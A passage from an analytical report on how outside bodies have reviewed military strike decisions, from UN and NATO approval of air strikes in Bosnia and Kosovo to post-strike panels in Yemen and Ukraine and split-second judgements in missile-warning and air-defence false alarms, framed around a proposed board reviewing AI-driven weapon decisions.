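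Yet the paperwork may have caused less of the delay than these hours suggest. Zagreb considered the written request of 9 July still valid and needed only word that the Serbs had attacked again. They did not attack until 11:00, and approval came 77 minutes later. The bombs fell two hours and 23 minutes after that, because the aircraft had left to refuel. Sarajevo had agreed to let them go because the morning was calm. If Zagreb had received a complete request by 08:00, the staff might have thought harder about keeping aircraft overhead, but that is a guess.

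The earlier requests, of 6 and 8 July, reached Sarajevo quickly, so a faster procedure would not have changed the outcome. Nicolai turned them down, applying the policy of the UN's leaders, who wanted to avoid another confrontation after the hostage crisis in May. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that Janvier insisted on this even after the hostages were free. According to SENSE, a news agency that covered the war crimes trials, Nicolai later testified that the air support came too late because the UN leadership had hesitated too long.

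Kofi Annan, who had headed UN peacekeeping in 1995 and signed the 1999 report as Secretary-General, gave four reasons for the reluctance. He and his colleagues feared that the UN would seem to have joined the war, that they could not stop the bombing once they had approved it, that it would disrupt humanitarian aid, and that the Serbs would take revenge on peacekeepers. The deferral on the night of 10 July is harder to classify. It fits the policy, but Karremans himself had advised waiting, and bombing infantry in the dark near friendly troops was risky.

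A Dutch television documentary alleged that the American, French and British leaders had decided on 28 May 1995 to suspend air strikes because of the hostages, The Irish Times reported. NIOD, the Dutch war-studies institute that published the main Dutch study of Srebrenica in 2002, examined air support again in a later survey, *De val van Srebrenica*. According to the peace organisation PAX, the survey found no secret agreement by the three countries to withhold air support systematically, but those countries had yet to release all their documents. Annan's staff also found no evidence that anyone had traded air power for the hostages' release.

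The early refusals probably did more damage than the lost hours on 11 July. Serb documents and officials indicate that the attackers at first wanted only the southern part of the enclave, and decided to take all of it when they saw that the UN would not stop them. A strike on the tank on 6 July might have changed that decision. It might also have led the Serbs to take hostages again, as they had at Gorazde and Pale.

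### The general who turned the key

On 21 July ministers from 15 countries met in London, and the British chairman announced that any attack on Gorazde would meet a "substantial and decisive response". NATO's council then authorised air strikes to defend Gorazde, and on 1 August extended the authorisation to Sarajevo, Tuzla and Bihać. Akashi worried that strikes would now be almost automatic. Boutros-Ghali overruled him and delegated the UN's authority to Janvier, the military commander, with immediate effect.

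On 28 August, shortly after 11:00, a mortar round killed 37 people in and around a Sarajevo market. Janvier was away on personal business, so the UN's authority to approve air strikes had passed to the commander in Sarajevo, the British general Rupert Smith. Smith waited because a group of his peacekeepers was still crossing Serb-held territory on its way out of Gorazde, and he hid his intentions from Mladić until they were over the border. He approved the strikes at about 20:00 without consulting his UN superiors or any of the countries that had supplied troops. Officials in New York learned of his decision six hours later.

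The bombing began at 03:00 on 30 August, 31 hours after Smith's decision, once the weather and technical preparations allowed. NATO and the UN had already approved targets for planning through a joint board, according to *Operation Deliberate Force*, a web history named after the campaign, so nobody had to debate individual targets that night. The campaign lasted about three weeks, including a pause of several days for talks. By 3 September, civilians could drive in and out of Sarajevo for the first time since May 1992.

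The shorter chain of approval does not explain all of this. The governments had changed their policy, and the UN had spent two months moving peacekeepers out of the Serbs' reach. If Smith had had the authority to approve strikes in May, with hundreds of soldiers exposed, he might have hesitated too. Bucknam also notes that most professional officers regard air power as one of several causes of the war's end, and a Croatian offensive in August had already weakened the Serb side.

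The UN lost much of its control, as Annan and his colleagues had feared. Akashi wrote to Karadžić that UN officials could not stop the operations. On 6 September, officials in New York asked why NATO was bombing targets in the far north of Bosnia and whether anyone had authorised it. Smith said afterwards that his force had become a combatant around Sarajevo. Annan still concluded that the use of force had helped to end the war.

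### Kosovo, 1999: allies as reviewers

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to end the Yugoslav campaign in Kosovo, and this time its air strikes did not need UN approval. Allied governments reviewed the sensitive targets instead. According to *NATO's secret battle*, an account on a private website, President Chirac of France obtained a veto over targets in Montenegro, and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, wanted one over everything struck by B-52 bombers flying from Britain. Chirac, Blair and President Clinton also wanted a veto over targets, such as power grids, where strikes might cause many casualties or affect large numbers of civilians. Clinton agreed to the French veto but complained that approval was already too slow. NATO's 19 members let its secretary general decide sensitive cases on their behalf, so commanders did not have to negotiate with each government separately.

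Some refusals hampered military operations. *Friction and Operational Problems*, a chapter on the air war, reports that commanders never got clearance to attack the most troublesome early-warning radars in Montenegro, so the Serbs usually knew when aircraft were coming. RFE/RL (1999) reported that Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, told the US Senate that France had repeatedly vetoed targets and may have prolonged the war. He would have hit the leadership and the electricity supply in Belgrade on the first night. In *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, Short called the result "victory by happenstance more than victory by design".

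His superiors were less bitter. *The NATO Way of War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that General Wesley Clark, the overall commander, called the air campaign's success the indispensable condition for everything else, and that the Pentagon's leaders gave NATO's solidarity part of the credit. If the vetoes kept reluctant governments in the coalition, that may have justified the delays. Short's claim is hard to test because nobody knows whether the alliance would have survived the first night of bombing he wanted.

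The allies were also fighting the war together. A government that vetoed a strike on a power station still wanted NATO to win, and it could state in advance which kinds of target worried it. The UN in Bosnia was trying to stay impartial, so almost any strike was a problem for it.

### When the reviewer refuses

A board with the power to suspend an attack could block it without voting against it. In Bosnia every strike needed the UN's approval, so a discouraging telephone call had the same effect as a formal refusal. The first two requests from Srebrenica never reached the officials who could approve them. On 10 July a member of the Security Council asked for a chronology of the requests, and the Secretariat's representative, who apparently did not know of those two, gave no clear answer. A board would therefore need to receive requests directly and keep a record of any that its staff turned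 away.

The UN was independent of NATO, but it had a stake in the outcome because thousands of its soldiers were within reach of Serb guns. Their safety influenced every decision, and the governments that had sent them worried about it too. On 10 July Janvier asked the Dutch government what it wanted, and apparently asked no other government. The Dutch answered that they would accept his decision even if the Serbs retaliated against Dutch soldiers, but the next day, during the bombing, Voorhoeve asked for it to stop. Experts from the Gulf states reviewing an American strike on Iran would face similar pressure, since Iran could retaliate against their cities.

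Bosnia also left open who answers for a refusal. During the argument over Bihać, Cot told Akashi that Akashi would bear all the responsibility if he said no. After Srebrenica, however, the survivors' lawyers, Van Diepen Van der Kroef Advocaten (2007), alleged that the Netherlands had obstructed close air support shortly before the town fell. The Dutch Supreme Court later held the Dutch state liable in connection with the massacre, as The Irish Times reported in *Hague finding on Srebrenica leaves UN immunity hanging in the air*. But that case concerned men whom Dutch soldiers had sent out of their compound, and it did not settle whether anyone owes compensation for withholding aircraft. The UN, whose officials had made those decisions, claimed immunity from national courts.

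Members of a regional board would probably ask for the same immunity, which would leave people with nobody to sue if they were harmed because the board wrongly blocked a strike. Without immunity, the members' incentives would depend on which mistakes the law punished. If they could be sued for blocking a strike but not for approving one, they would have good reason to approve strikes.

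## Panels that examined strikes afterwards in Yemen and Ukraine

A panel that examines attacks only afterwards cannot wrongly block one, so a state at war has less reason to refuse it. Two expert bodies have done this kind of review in recent wars. The Joint Incidents Assessment Team examined air strikes in Yemen for the countries carrying them out, and its members came from the region. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a permanent body created by treaty, investigated an explosion in eastern Ukraine in 2017 and belonged to neither side. Neither body reviewed decisions made by AI, but a board that did would face the same problems of membership and evidence.

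### The attackers' own panel in Yemen

In March 2015 a Saudi-led coalition of Arab states began bombing the Houthis, the armed movement that had seized Yemen's capital, Sanaa. Human Rights Watch's *Hiding Behind the Coalition*, the fullest study of the coalition's Joint Incidents Assessment Team, reports that by August 2018 the UN human rights office had documented 6,592 civilian deaths in the war and attributed most of the civilian casualties to coalition air strikes.

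The coalition announced the team in February 2016. Asharq Al-Awsat, a Saudi-owned newspaper, lists the members' countries as Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Yemen, Qatar, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The team had about 14 members, with military and legal experience. Their mandate was to establish facts, collect evidence and make recommendations about "claims and accidents" in coalition operations. They could recommend compensation or discipline, but the coalition's governments decided whether to act.

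The team has never explained how it chooses cases or when it interviews witnesses. Its statements cite flight schedules, satellite images and aerial footage, and in one case the rules of engagement and testimony from the personnel involved. An outside panel would struggle to obtain most of this material. The team also visited Yemen at least once, in January 2023, according to Arab News' *Yemen coalition investigators reveal outcome of probes into 4 alleged attacks* (2023).

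The team cleared the coalition in ten of the first 14 strikes it examined (Human Rights Watch, 2017). By July 2018 it had announced its 79th investigation, and Human Rights Watch had located 75 of its reports. The team recommended some form of assistance to victims in about 12 of those reports (16%), often without finding fault. It recommended disciplinary action or further investigation in two (under 3%). In most of the rest, it found that the attack was lawful, that the coalition had not carried it out, or that the harm was unintentional.

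One of the two cases was the bombing of a funeral in Sanaa in October 2016, which killed at least 100 people. The team found that a group allied to Yemen's president had supplied false intelligence, and that an air operations centre in Yemen had ordered the strike without the coalition command's approval. Yemen's human rights commission reported that the government then dismissed the officers involved and referred them to a military court. A panel appointed by the warring states can therefore lead to discipline, but this one blamed the weakest partner, and the coalition has never named the country whose aircraft dropped the bomb.

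The low share of adverse findings does not prove bias. If most of the strikes were lawful, an honest panel would also have cleared most of them. A better test is to compare the team's findings with outside evidence about the same strikes.

### The market at Mastaba

On 15 March 2016, coalition aircraft bombed a market at Mastaba, in north-western Yemen. The team concluded that the attack was lawful, but Human Rights Watch concluded that it was not.

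| | Assessment team | Human Rights Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Was the market active? | Only on Thursdays, and the strike came on a Tuesday | Residents said stalls and shops opened every day |
| Who was there? | A large gathering of Houthi recruits nearby | A crowd of civilians and perhaps ten fighters |
| Civilian deaths | Those making the claim had given no proof | At least 97, including 25 children |
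| Evidence cited | "Solid intelligence", which the team did not publish | A site visit 13 days later, 23 witnesses, medical staff at two hospitals and bomb remnants |

A UN team had reached the site the day after the strike, and its findings also contradicted the assessment team's. The coalition's own spokesman further weakened the assessment team's case when he said on 16 March that people bought and sold qat, a mild stimulant, in the area. The coalition therefore evidently knew it was a place of trade.

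Human Rights Watch could not see the coalition's intelligence, and there may have been a gathering. It reported a Houthi checkpoint about 250 metres away and the possible use of a market building as a barracks. Even if the target was lawful, the attack also had to be proportionate. The team avoided assessing proportionality by treating the market as inactive. Even if it could not safely visit a Houthi-held area, it could have tested that assumption by telephoning a few people in Mastaba.

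Human Rights Watch disputed the team's facts or legal reasoning on 17 strikes, including the one on Mastaba. Another was an attack near a cement factory in Amran, which the UN human rights office had misprinted as February 2015 instead of February 2016. The team answered that the coalition did not yet exist in February 2015 and went no further, although the rest of the UN document made the misprint obvious.

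The strike on Beit Sahdan, a village north of Sanaa, is closer to an error that image-recognition software might make. The team said aircrew mistook a drilling rig at an unfinished well for a missile launcher, and called this an "unintended mistake". That may explain the first bomb, but witnesses said that aircraft returned at least 12 more times, about 15 minutes apart, after villagers had come to collect the bodies. At least 31 civilians died. A reviewer who asks only how the first misidentification happened will miss the more serious failure, that nobody corrected it all morning.

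The UN Security Council's Panel of Experts on Yemen re-examined four strikes that the team had reviewed, and still found strong evidence that the coalition had broken the law. It also found clear evidence of air strikes in two cases where the team had said the coalition carried out none. The Yemeni organisation Mwatana, which has field researchers across the country, disputes many more of the team's findings. Its report *False Exonerations* (2023) discusses the 2019 bombing of a detention centre in Dhamar. The team accepted that coalition forces did not know the building held detainees, although the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had visited it and the UN panel had named it as a detention centre in a report a year earlier.

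The critics may have missed some Houthi fighters, because people living under Houthi rule may be afraid to tell a researcher where fighters were sleeping. But Human Rights Watch reported Houthi fighters at several of the sites, including a centre for blind students, which makes it more credible on the sites where it found none. The critics also chose which cases to dispute, so their work does not give an overall error rate for the team.

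### What the findings were used for

The team's legal counsel, Mansour Al-Mansour, told Asharq Al-Awsat that its members work independently, professionally and transparently. In the same interview, he said the team preferred not to announce how many incidents it had investigated. When Human Rights Watch wrote to the coalition's members, only Qatar replied, and it had already left the coalition after a dispute with its neighbours.

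In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office*, the British government, which was selling weapons to Saudi Arabia, welcomed the team's 41 reports to date as proof of the coalition's willingness to conduct "thorough, transparent and conclusive investigations". US Secretary of State Rex Tillerson was more guarded. He told Congress in 2017 that the Saudis said they had changed their procedures as the team recommended, but that Washington had not been able to verify this.

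British courts also considered how far ministers could rely on such investigations. In 2017 the High Court upheld the government's arms licences, partly because of Saudi efforts to investigate incidents. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in June 2019, holding that ministers had acted unlawfully by not even trying to judge whether earlier strikes had broken the laws of war. Ministers then had to assess the strikes themselves and could no longer rely on the existence of a Saudi review process. A year after the appeal ruling, the government said it had made those assessments and found only isolated incidents, and it resumed licensing. A second legal challenge failed in 2023.

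The timing of the team's reports also suited the coalition. The team released a large batch on 12 September 2017, while the UN Human Rights Council was debating an international inquiry, and Saudi diplomats used the reports to argue that no inquiry was needed. The Council still created the UN Group of Eminent International and Regional Experts on Yemen.

Victims gained very little. Mwatana spoke to five people affected by three of the strikes for which the team had recommended help. None had received anything, and nobody had contacted them. In July 2018 the Saudi king pardoned all military personnel who had served in the Yemen operation, lifting their "military and disciplinary penalties".

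### A commission that needs permission

The Fact-Finding Commission (IHFFC) has the independence that the Yemen team lacked, but it has hardly worked. Article 90 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions provides for 15 members, who include doctors, judges, military experts, diplomats and legal scholars. The states that accept the Commission's authority elect them every five years. The IHFFC said in a statement to the UN that 78 of the 175 states that have joined the protocol accept its authority.

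A state that accepts the Commission's authority agrees in advance to inquiries requested by any other state that has done the same. In other situations, a party to the conflict can request an inquiry only if the other side consents. Braverman (2026), in *Fact-Finding in International Law*, traces this rule to a compromise between governments that wanted compulsory inquiries and others that saw them as an attack on their sovereignty. She adds that many commissioners think the conditions were meant to keep the Commission from ever operating.

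The Commission carried out no investigation for a quarter of a century. After the American attack on the Kunduz hospital in 2015, it offered its services but did not get the consent it needed, according to the ICRC's *The Independent Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2018). Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019. The Russian Foreign Ministry argued that the Commission had never functioned effectively, and the Russian law, as reported by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, included the complaint that Russia was paying yearly contributions without having a member.

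The Commission holds that the consent rule covers only formal inquiries. Article 90 also lets it use its "good offices", meaning its help as a neutral go-between, to restore respect for the laws of war. The Commission therefore believes it can investigate at the request of one affected party if it calls the work good offices. Braverman supports this reading but admits that it can be challenged, since the Commission's own rules treat good offices as something that follows an inquiry. A government that disliked a finding could reject it on those grounds.

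### The explosion near Pryshyb

On 23 April 2017 an armoured vehicle blew up on a track near Pryshyb, a village in the part of Ukraine's Luhansk region held by Russian-backed separatists. The vehicle belonged to monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 member states include Russia and Ukraine. The blast killed Joseph Stone, an American paramedic, and injured the two other people on board.

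Both sides quickly treated the explosion as a deliberate crime. Ukrainian prosecutors classed it as terrorism. The next day separatist officials said they had found the hideout of Ukrainian saboteurs 500 to 700 metres from the site, according to Interfax's *OSCE vehicle blown up in Luhansk region by Three Ukrainian saboteurs* (2017).

Austria, which chaired the OSCE that year, suggested bringing in the Commission, and the two organisations signed an agreement on 18 May. Ukraine could probably have requested a formal inquiry into Russian conduct, although Braverman says one would have failed for lack of Russian consent. Both countries had accepted the Commission's competence, and Russia did not withdraw its acceptance until 2019. Ukraine made no request, and the OSCE could not make one because it was neither a state nor a party to the war.

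The investigators inspected the site and the wrecked vehicle, interviewed witnesses, and had medical experts study the injuries. They presented their report on 7 September, 16 weeks after the agreement and nearly 20 after the blast. They warned that evidence might have disappeared or deteriorated before they arrived, according to the OSCE's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Independent Forensic Investigation*.

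The investigators concluded that the vehicle had most likely hit a Russian-made TM-62M anti-tank mine, probably laid only a day or two earlier. The mine lay on a slight bend, where front and rear wheels follow different paths, so other vehicles could have passed without setting it off. The monitors rarely used the track and had planned the patrol late, so anyone who laid the mine beforehand could hardly have expected them. There was also little opportunity to lay it while the patrol was under way. The investigators therefore thought it unlikely that the monitors were the target.

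The investigators still found a breach of the laws of war. Civilians commonly drove along the road, so anyone who had recently laid an anti-vehicle mine there had used it indiscriminately. This finding did not depend on knowing who laid the mine, and the investigators did not say who had. OSCE (2017) explained that criminal responsibility was outside their mandate.

Braverman calls the result highly accurate and says it helped the monitors continue their work. The reasoning in the summary is persuasive, but she had not seen the full report, which went only to the OSCE's Secretary General and Permanent Council. Her evidence therefore doesn't fully support her claim about its accuracy.

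### Four tests of independence

| | Yemen team | Commission's Ukraine inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the investigators? | The coalition whose strikes they reviewed | The Commission's vice-president, a Chilean diplomat, in consultation with the OSCE's head |
| Who paid? | Presumably the coalition's governments | The OSCE reimbursed the Commission's expenses |
| Who controlled the evidence? | The coalition held the flight records and footage, and the Houthis held many of the sites | The separatists controlled the site |
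| Who published? | Mostly the Saudi state news agency | The OSCE, which released only a short summary |

How members were appointed probably mattered most in Yemen. The team has not published its members' military posts or reporting lines, so outsiders cannot tell whether a member was reviewing a former commander. No single country has much influence over the Commission's elections, but a state may end up trusting none of the members, as Russia complained.

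The Ukraine inquiry does not fully pass these tests either. The OSCE employed the victims, funded the inquiry and had a say in choosing the investigators, who signed non-disclosure undertakings, according to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent's *Support of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission*. The OSCE also had reason to welcome the finding that nobody had aimed at its staff. There is no sign that it influenced the result, but influence would be easier to rule out if a standing fund had paid for the inquiry and the full report were public. Braverman argues that armies share more with investigators who promise confidentiality. That is plausible, but it means the public has to trust a conclusion it cannot check.

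Control of the evidence is harder to fix through appointments or funding. In April 2024 Israeli strikes killed seven people working with the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, including a Pole and an Australian. Poland accepted the Commission's good offices, and the Commission delivered a confidential report that October. Australia sent its own special adviser to Israel. In the account published by the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (2024), the adviser reports that Israel granted every request, including one to watch 90 minutes of unedited drone footage, though without sound. Israel could have refused any of these requests. According to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA statement* (2026), Israel dropped its own investigation in August 2026, and Poland expressed "great" disappointment and summoned the Israeli ambassador. A board reviewing AI-only decisions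 would also depend on the attacker for evidence unless the rules required each weapon's logs to go to a third party automatically, before anyone knew which attacks would be disputed.

### Knowing the place and taking a side

The legal judgements on the Mastaba and Pryshyb strikes depended on ordinary local facts, namely which days people went to market at Mastaba and whether they drove down a certain track at Pryshyb. Someone from the area could have supplied either fact immediately, which is the best argument for putting regional experts on a board.

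The members of the Yemen team came from Yemen and nearby states, yet they accepted that the market was active only on Thursdays. Mwatana is also regional, but it reached very different conclusions about the coalition's strikes because its researchers visited the sites and did not work for the governments responsible. Being from the region helps reviewers little if they do not ask local people or have a reason to avoid the answer.

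Alliances within a region also shift. A Qatari served on the original team, but Qatar fell out with its neighbours in 2017 and left the coalition. A year later it told Human Rights Watch that its forces had only guarded the Saudi border, which the organisation could not verify. A Qatari reviewer might have been too lenient towards Saudi pilots in 2016 and too harsh in 2018.

One solution is to choose members from neighbours that have stayed out of the war. Oman borders Yemen and never joined the coalition, so Omani experts would have been an obvious choice, though a small state may hesitate to condemn a powerful neighbour. Another is to call regional experts as witnesses and leave the vote to people from further away. The Ukraine inquiry partly separated knowledge from judgement in this way. The OSCE's monitors knew the roads and their own patrol habits, while a Chilean led the team that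 decided what those facts meant.

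## Missile warnings and air defence: review in minutes or seconds

The investigators at Pryshyb spent 16 weeks on one mine, but officers who watch for nuclear missiles have had a few minutes to judge an alarm, and an American air-defence crew in Kuwait in 2003 had about one minute. Both the officers and the crew had to decide whether to believe a machine's warning before it was too late to respond.

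### Two false attacks on American screens

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, combines satellite and radar reports and sends warnings to other command posts. On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet attack entered the live system, and NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House papers, records how officers recognised the error. Within a minute, staff at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, saw signs that did not fit a real mass attack. Some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. The satellites were working and showed no launches, and the radars were working and showed nothing coming from the sea. A conference of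 duty officers judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters still took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

The six-minute figure comes from Defense Secretary Harold Brown, who was writing to reassure President Carter. The National Security Archive also reports that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's account. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

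The next serious alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at SAC showed two missiles coming from submarines. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records it minute by minute. The count soon jumped to 200, and in under two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen, which had been clear, showed 200, and later 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

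*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate inquiry, lists three reasons officers had to disbelieve the screens. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of a real attack, and the displays differed between command posts. Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent circuit. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a blank attack message to test the lines, and the circuit had replaced some of the zeros in that message with twos.

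At Minab, everyone who reviewed the target relied on the same wrong record. The officers in 1980 could check the computer's message against the sensors that were supposed to be its source, which helped them more than having extra people read the same screen would have.

They also had a lot of practice. Hart and Goldwater count 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 about sensor readings or equipment changes, and 78 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in 1979 and the first half of 1980 led to a conference at the next level, which brought in more senior officers, and none reached the level that includes the president. An outside board called in only for the gravest alarms would have had four cases in 18 months, too few for its members to learn what an ordinary false alarm looks like.

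The June alarm also exposed weaknesses. Officers disbelieved the data within minutes, but they did not close the senior conference until 32 minutes after the first false display. A land-based Soviet missile would have arrived in about 30 minutes. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same staff could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one.

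Official judgements of the danger differ. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, said the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officers might have been more nervous if the alarms had come during a confrontation with Moscow or a Soviet missile test. That is plausible, and the good result in 1980 does not rule it out.

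### What Petrov knew in September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) conclude in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

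Petrov's evidence was weaker than the Americans' had been. He later cited the silence of the ground radars, but they could see missiles only after these had risen above the horizon. Forden and colleagues put the radars' warning at about 15 minutes and the satellites' at perhaps 30. For roughly the first quarter of an hour after a real launch, then, the radars would have shown nothing. Petrov decided in less than five minutes. In terms of probability:

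odds of an attack after checking the radar = odds before × P(radar silent | attack) ÷ P(radar silent | false alarm)

Five minutes after a launch, both probabilities are close to one, so the silence should hardly have changed his mind. In November 1979, by contrast, American satellites should have detected launches at once, so their silence was strong evidence that there had been none.

Petrov doubted the alarm partly because the screen showed only five missiles, and his briefings had led him to expect a massive American attack. He also knew that the system had flaws. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department that wrote its algorithms. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said the alarm's very high confidence rating made him more suspicious, because he doubted that a signal could have passed all 28 or 29 of the system's checks in those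 conditions. Even so, he put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. A foreign expert on duty that night would have known much less about the software.

Accounts also differ on how long Petrov had to decide. Russia Matters reports that he had ten minutes, while Petrov said that no rule set a limit. He became sure that the alarm was false only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

Petrov made the right call on thin evidence, but the surviving record does not show that he prevented a war. The alert may have gone to the General Staff automatically, in which case his superiors already had it and he added only his opinion that it was wrong. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on nuclear forces, says the leaders would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating.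 Petrov believed that his colleagues, trained to follow orders, would have reported an attack. Nobody can test that, or know what the leaders would have done if he had confirmed the alarm.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both men aboard the aircraft.

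The inquiry summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* found several causes. The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado matched it as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the description should have been narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the aircraft's identification system, which should have answered a coded radio challenge, had also failed. FlightGlobal reports that the crew were working alone because part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf, and that they fired when the Tornado was 25 km away.

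The crew could see only a symbol and a classification, and the aircraft had not replied. They had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry thought that if they had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. A short delay would therefore probably have saved the Tornado, but it could have killed the crew on the ground if the object had been a missile.

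In early April a Patriot system shot down an American F/A-18 after misidentifying it as a ballistic missile. The pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, died instantly, according to The Register (2004).

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the Pentagon independent advice, found that the Patriot air defence system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That design makes sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

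Those figures show how a low error rate can still be dangerous. Of the eleven targets, nine were missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so nearly a fifth were friendly. Measured against 41,000 sorties, the same two mistaken shoot-downs give a rate of about one in 20,000, which might look excellent in a trial. A test with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft would have hidden this problem. It could also have led the designers to accept a broad definition of a missile, since missing a real one would have seemed the greater risk.

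The board recommended repairing the identification system, linking Patriot better with other air-defence radars, giving operators more control over major actions and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. Its members were largely insiders, including several retired generals or employees of defence firms, but they were outside the crews' chain of command and had ten months for their work. The full report is classified, so only a summary is public.

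### The Vincennes: correct data, wrong reading

More human control would not have helped in the best-known case of a warship shooting down an airliner by mistake. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

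The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. Aegis had shown the aircraft climbing, as an airliner leaving an airport would, but several crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The aircraft was also sending a civilian identification code, but an operator reported a military one, probably picked up from another aircraft at the airport. Once someone had called the contact an F-14, others interpreted later data to fit that identification. The captain, Will Rogers, heard the false descent reports while he was directing a surface battle, and the aircraft did not answer his radio warnings.

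The inquiry found that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate USS Sides, later wrote that he had looked at the same aircraft and judged it no threat. He had his own radar, long experience and a radio link to the Vincennes, but did not stop the attack.

A rule that always favoured the person over the machine could have helped only in Kuwait, where the Patriot crew trusted a wrong classification. The Vincennes crew overlooked good data, so a clear warning that the altitude readings contradicted the reports would have been more useful there. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a smaller display and call it out.

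### Counting the minutes

The time left for an outsider in any of these cases is

time left = warning time − time for the state's own staff to judge − time for its commander to decide − time to carry out the order

Satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a land-based Soviet missile. If staff take six minutes to judge an alarm and the president takes three to seven to decide, 12 to 21 minutes remain, minus the time needed to send and carry out the order. The three-to-seven-minute figure comes from former CIA director Robert Gates, quoted by the National Security Archive. Gates says that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a night call about an alarm and was one minute from calling the president when he learned that it was false. Gates dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association dates it to June 1980.

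Missiles launched from submarines close to the coast leave far less time. Radars of the late 1960s gave three to seven minutes' warning of them, so a six-minute assessment could use up all of that time before the president heard of the warning.

| Case | Detection | Decision by those on duty | Last moment to act | Left for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | False submarine missiles appear on screen | Under 6 minutes | 3 to 7 minutes after warning, if real | A minute at best |
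| NORAD, June 1980 | Count rises from 2 to 200 | Disbelieved within minutes, closed after 32 | 3 to 7 minutes for submarine missiles, about 30 for land-based ones | None if the missiles come from submarines |
| Petrov, September 1983 | Satellite reports five launches | Under 5 minutes | Up to 30 minutes after the alarm | Some minutes, which Soviet leaders would also have needed |
| Vincennes, July 1988 | About 7 minutes before firing | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Before a real fighter could attack | None |
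| Patriot and Tornado, March 2003 | Computer classifies the aircraft as a missile | About 1 minute | Perhaps 30 seconds after the crew fired, if real | None |

The Patriot entry in the fourth column is based on an assumed missile speed of 800 metres a second, at which the missile would cover the last 25 km in 31 seconds. The defending missile takes part of that time to reach its target, so the actual deadline for a decision was earlier.

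Reviewers need time just to join the conversation. In March 1980, Soviet test missiles seemed at first to threaten North America. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, joined the conference call within a minute of its opening, according to his report to Brzezinski, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). The call lasted five minutes. Odom was a White House insider and already had a line in place. A regional board that joined as quickly would have used up the Patriot crew's one minute before anyone had explained the case, even if no other cases were waiting.

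Nobody outside the battery could therefore have reviewed the decision to fire at the Tornado. But many of the choices that led to it were made days or years earlier. Before the war, reviewers could have questioned the broad definition of an anti-radiation missile, the rules for self-defence, and the decision to let a battery operate without its full communications. After a circuit failed in June 1980, NORAD stopped using a blank attack message to test its lines and gave its own staff a display of what they were sending to other posts. An outside engineer could have suggested both changes before the failure.

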